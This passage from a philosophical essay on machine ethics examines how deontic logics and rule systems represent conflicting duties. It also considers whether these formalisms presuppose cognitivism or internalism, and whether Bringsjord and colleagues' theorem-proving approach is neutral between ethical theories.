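I find this reply convincing for the dinner, since few friends would say that a parent who was at the hospital had wronged them. It is less convincing for Sophie, because neither child's claim is strong enough to defeat the other's. A defender can say that her only duty was to save one child or the other, as in the second definition based on maximal subsets. But that is hard to accept as a full account of what she owed the child she gave up.

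An engineer need not settle this dispute to see that a system should keep some record of the promise, since both sides agree that the parent owes the friend something. The methods differ greatly here:

| Method | What remains of the duty to meet the friend |
|---|---|
| Not combining duties | The whole duty |
| Maximal subsets | The whole duty, or only "meet or help" |
| Defeasible rules | No derived duty |
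| GenEth | A low score for keeping promises |
| Weak constraints | A penalty in the solver's total, but no duty in the solution |
| Formal Raising | A recorded violation |
| SLEEC rules | Whatever the hedge clause requires |

With defeasible rules or weak constraints, a general rule such as "if you ought to do something and don't, apologise" has no effect, because the program never derives that the parent ought to meet the friend. The designer can instead write "if you promised and did not come, apologise", with an exception for cases where the friend has released the parent from the promise. This rule depends on the promise, not the duty, so both sides of the dispute can accept it.

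Marcus also concluded that people should arrange their lives and institutions so that such conflicts are rare. A hospital can do this only if it knows about its conflicts. The Pac-Man supervisor writes a report whenever no compliant action is available, and Neufeld and colleagues used these reports to improve the norms. But when a priority settles a conflict, the chosen action counts as compliant and the supervisor writes no report. A robot could therefore break a promise to a patient every evening because its schedule was too full, without the supervisor ever reporting it.

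## What the formalisms assume about the nature of moral claims

People who disagree about whether the parent still had a duty to meet the friend seem to disagree about a fact. Cognitivists think they do, while non-cognitivists think the appearance is misleading. Most deontic logics appear cognitivist, because O(p) behaves in them like any other sentence.

### The argument from truth values

The argument that these systems presuppose cognitivism has three steps:

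1. The semantics makes O(p) true or false at every world.
2. A valid proof preserves truth, so a proof of O(p) from true premises shows that O(p) is true.
3. In machine ethics, O(p) stands for a moral claim. Moral claims are therefore true or false.

Innala (2000), in *On the Non-Neutrality of Deontic Logic*, accepts the conclusion and calls the mainstream systems "premised on cognitivism". Whether the conclusion follows depends on what O(p) means.

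| O(m) as | Does it have a truth value? | Do proofs preserve truth? | Does cognitivism follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a moral fact | yes | yes | yes |
| a report of a code | yes | only if the code requires whatever follows from it | no |
| the expression of a plan or attitude | only in a minimal or relative sense | yes, in the same sense | no |

The argument works on the first reading, but SDL then commits its users to more than cognitivism. Error theorists are cognitivists who think that moral judgements are always false, because nothing in the world corresponds to them. SDL rules this view out, since its theorem O(p ∨ ¬p) implies that at least one obligation exists. It also defines P(p) as ¬O(¬p), so anyone who denies all obligations has to accept that everything is permitted, including torture. Error theorists could reply that P(p) only means that no obligation forbids p, which is not a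 moral endorsement, but this would not remove the trivial obligation O(p ∨ ¬p).

On the second reading, O(m) is true because of what the hospital's rulebook contains, which non-cognitivists can readily accept. Innala objects that this reading preserves truth values but leaves little logic beyond ordinary propositional logic. A rulebook can contain the rule "deliver the medicine and record the delivery" without containing the rule "deliver the medicine", so O(p ∧ q) → O(p) fails. Counting whatever follows from the rules as required, as Åqvist's operator for norm-propositions does, would restore the inference, but it requires an account of how one rule can follow from another, which is Jørgensen's dilemma again. Innala adds that a code may record only the will of a dictator, so true reports about it may have nothing to do with what anyone really ought to do.

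### Plans inside an "if"

The third reading has trouble with conditionals. People can accept the rule "if the robot ought to deliver the medicine, it ought to charge its battery" without planning for the delivery, so "ought to deliver" does not express such a plan there. But if the same words do express a plan when they stand alone, the argument from the rule and "the robot ought to deliver" to "it ought to charge" uses them in two senses and is therefore invalid. This is the Frege–Geach problem, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Cognitivism in Ethics* lists beside Jørgensen's dilemma as a problem about moral inference. One reply uses a minimal notion of truth, on which "it is true that the robot ought to deliver" adds nothing to "the robot ought to deliver". Anyone who plans for the delivery can then call O(m) true and say that the argument preserves truth. This justifies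 using the word "true", but it doesn't explain how the meaning of the conditional depends on the meanings of its parts.

Allan Gibbard's version of non-cognitivism, as Chrisman describes it in *Metanormative Theory and the Meaning of Deontic Modals*, adds norms to the possible worlds of the usual semantics, so that the truth of a sentence can depend on a pair (w, n) of a world and a set of norms. A pair can represent the outlook of someone who has settled every question of fact and of what to do. "O(m) is true at (w, n)" then means that this person accepts O(m). An argument is valid if nobody with such an outlook could accept the premises and reject the conclusion. A set of pairs can represent someone who is undecided, which distinguishes "I have no view about the delivery" from "the robot need not deliver".

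If every set of norms counts at least one world as ideal relative to each world, the formulas that hold at every pair of a world and a set of norms are exactly the theorems of standard deontic logic (SDL). A non-cognitivist can therefore use the same theorem prover as a cognitivist and get the same proofs. The argument from truth values fails at its third step, because a truth value in a model can represent what a person accepts.

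The non-cognitivist still has to justify the axioms. Axiom D becomes a requirement of coherence, which is reasonable for plans, since nobody can both deliver and not deliver. It is less reasonable for feelings, since a parent can, without being confused, disapprove both of letting the friend down and of leaving the child. Someone who combines SDL with non-cognitivism therefore has to hold that moral judgements are more like plans than emotions.

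Chrisman argues that we can give "ought" ordinary truth conditions without treating it as a description of how things are. On his proposal, "Jack and Mary ought to leave" is true if the command "Jack and Mary, leave!" is legitimate at every relevant pair of a world and a norm. Some philosophers will take these truth conditions to describe a complicated part of reality that includes merely possible norms. Others, called inferentialists, will say they only spell out what speakers commit themselves to and must defend if challenged.

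DCEC, the calculus behind the double-effect checker, shows that a logic can assume cognitivism without using truth values. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define its operators by rules of proof instead of possible worlds, so the first step of the argument does not apply. But cognitivism also includes the psychological claim that moral judgements are beliefs. SDL cannot express that claim, whereas DCEC represents an agent's moral judgement as a formula beginning with B, for belief. A non-cognitivist could use the formula only by taking "belief" in a minimal sense too.

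### The easiest theory to build

Engineers cannot wait for philosophers to settle these questions. In *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, Frank and Klincewicz (2016) ask which metaethical theory would require the least of someone who wants a machine to make moral judgements.

Realists, who think moral facts exist independently of what anyone believes, might hope for a machine that detects moral facts people miss. Frank and Klincewicz consider this far beyond present engineering. Even if somebody built one, people could check its answers only against their own values and considered judgements, so it is unclear when they should trust the machine over themselves. A machine that simulates human moral judgement, much as a forecasting model simulates the weather, is more feasible and is compatible with every metaethical theory.

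For the simulation they recommend cognitivism, because beliefs have contents that a program can store as sentences or symbols. Non-cognitivism would require the engineer to simulate emotions and desires, and nobody knows how to program what fear or happiness feels like. They also recommend externalism, the view that a moral judgement need not motivate the person who makes it, because the engineer then doesn't have to build motivation into the judgement. Adding antirealism makes the combination the least demanding, since the machine doesn't have to detect moral facts. They note that this combination comes close to fictionalism, which holds that moral judgements are systematically mistaken but worth making for practical reasons.

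Frank and Klincewicz do not present this as evidence that the combination is true. They caution that ease of implementation can never make up for a theory's getting morality wrong. They are right, because ease of implementation depends on the available tools. Their examples, Prolog, Lisp, and the cognitive architectures SOAR and ACT-R, all work with explicit symbols. The case for cognitivism would look different to someone training a neural network, which doesn't store its beliefs as separate sentences.

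The preference for cognitivism is doubtful even as engineering advice. The difficulty about feelings arises only if moral judgements are emotions. If they are plans or prescriptions, a machine needs goals and priorities, which programs have had for decades. Kowalski and Satoh's framework represents duties as goals and has no operator for "ought", so it is arguably closer to a non-cognitivist machine than to a cognitivist one.

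Fictionalism also fits SDL poorly, because SDL's theorems include an obligation that fictionalists would have to count as mistaken. They could read O(p) as "according to the moral fiction, p is obligatory", but O(p) would then be a claim about a story instead of a rule.

### What moves the machine

Motivational internalists think that nobody can make a moral judgement without being at least somewhat motivated to act on it, though other motives may be stronger. Externalists think that a moral belief motivates people only when combined with something else, such as a desire to be a good person.

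The hospital robots fit the externalist picture, because their duties lead to action only through the separate assumption that they fulfil their stringent obligations. In a working robot, some part of the controller has to make that assumption true. If an engineer removed that part, the prover would derive the same duties, but the robots would not deliver the patient's pain medication. An engineer could even make the robots do the opposite of what the prover derives they ought to do, without changing the proofs.

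An internalist would conclude that the prover makes no moral judgements. According to Frank and Klincewicz, internalists say that psychopaths, who can tell right from wrong but do not care, make moral judgements only in an "inverted comma" sense, in that they report what others call wrong. Similarly, the prover works out what is obligatory under the overseers' code. An externalist can reply that psychopaths do make moral judgements, and that a lack of motivation is no reason to deny that the prover makes them too.

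The internalist might instead say that the *whole robot* judges, with the prover and the controller as its parts. DCEC gives this idea some support. In a simplified version by Govindarajulu and colleagues, an agent that believes φ, and believes that it ought to see to ψ given φ, thereby has ψ as a goal. If rules of proof give "ought" its meaning, then the link between judgement and motivation is part of that meaning, and this is very close to internalism. The 2017 rule is further from internalism because it applies only if the agent really has the duty, so a robot that was sincerely mistaken about its duty would get no intention from it. Internalists think that mistaken moral judgements motivate too.

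Weakness of will is a further test. *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof* (Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues, 2014) starts from a man who knows that he ought not to drink until he passes out, earnestly wants not to, and does it anyway in lively company. Internalists can accept this case, since the man is motivated but not strongly enough. The 2017 rules cannot represent it, because they lead from a recognised duty to the act. A logic that allows for weak-willed agents needs a looser connection between recognising a duty and acting on it.

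None of this is evidence for externalism about people. The prover's conclusions have no effect by themselves because engineers separated deriving a duty from acting on it. They had a good practical reason to do so, since it lets people inspect a verdict before the robot acts.

### Is the method neutral between ethical theories?

Bringsjord and colleagues wrote that they "express no preferences over ethical theories". The hospital example is a good test of this claim. In it, they choose code K⋆ because only K⋆ guarantees the best outcome.

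A rule consequentialist chooses rules by asking which ones lead to the best results if people follow them. A Kantian overseer might choose the same code because ending H1's life support to obtain organs would use H1 merely as a means. That overseer would not need to know which outcome ranks first. Someone who believes in divine commands would ask what God has commanded.

If the overseers rank the outcomes by how well they comply with a Kantian code, they have already chosen the code, and the query can show only that following it leads to compliance. That is useful for finding gaps in a code, but not for choosing between theories. *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (2023), part of an exchange with Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, objects that their approach needs a mechanism for choosing an ethical principle autonomously. An independent ranking of outcomes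 could provide one, but the approach would then no longer be neutral between ethical theories.

There is a separate doubt about the logic, which Bringsjord and colleagues themselves call Horty's "utilitarian formulation". Its semantics derives duties from the values of histories, so even a Kantian who writes "R1 ought to keep H1 on life support" is making a claim about those values.

They would probably reply first that they rank the outcomes with symbols instead of utilities. They can also point out that the prover uses the logic's rules of proof, not its semantics, so it never compares the values of histories. A Kantian can therefore accept the theorems without accepting Horty's explanation of why they hold. Finally, the method allows logics other than Horty's. Govindarajulu and colleagues report that researchers have used DCEC to model double effect, weakness of will and virtue ethics.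 The double-effect checker combines prohibitions with a sum of utilities, which neither a strict Kantian nor a strict utilitarian would do.

This is a good answer to the charge of utilitarianism, but it does not establish neutrality. Innala calls a logic *weakly* non-neutral if its models reflect a particular ethical theory but its theorems are the same as those of a rival logic, and *strongly* non-neutral if the theorems differ. The defence shows at most that Horty's values are a case of weak non-neutrality. The theorems still exclude some ethical theories, including any that allow a person to have conflicting duties.

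SDL and Horty's logic also conflict with a standard form of consequentialism, even though Horty's logic has a utilitarian semantics. In *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, Nair (2021) discusses Michael Zimmerman's example of a man invited to a former girlfriend's wedding. The best thing he could do is accept and behave well. He is able to do so, but if he accepted, he would in fact behave badly, which is worse than declining. On this form of consequentialism, people ought to do something if the outcome of doing it would be better than the outcome of not doing it. By that test, the man ought to accept and behave well, but it is false that he ought to accept. Both logics rule out this combination because they have O(p ∧ q) → O(p) as a theorem.

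Bas van Fraassen thought that deontic logic should not rest on any thesis that rules out a tenable ethical position. Innala replies that no logic of this kind can meet that standard. A logic of time, for instance, has to differ between Newton's universe and Einstein's. Innala recommends betterness orderings as the most flexible framework because users can interpret the ranking in many ways. Still, Innala claims only "relative neutrality" for these orderings.

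Nair suggests two other replies to the demand for neutrality. One is to stop calling these systems logic in the strict sense and treat them as formal theories, which have to be tested against moral arguments like any other theory. The other, which Nair prefers, is that logic was never neutral, because it is a very abstract theory of reality and has to be judged against all the evidence, including arguments from moral philosophy. On either view, Bringsjord and colleagues cannot defend axiom D to an overseer who believes in moral dilemmas just by saying that it belongs to the logic rather than the ethical code.
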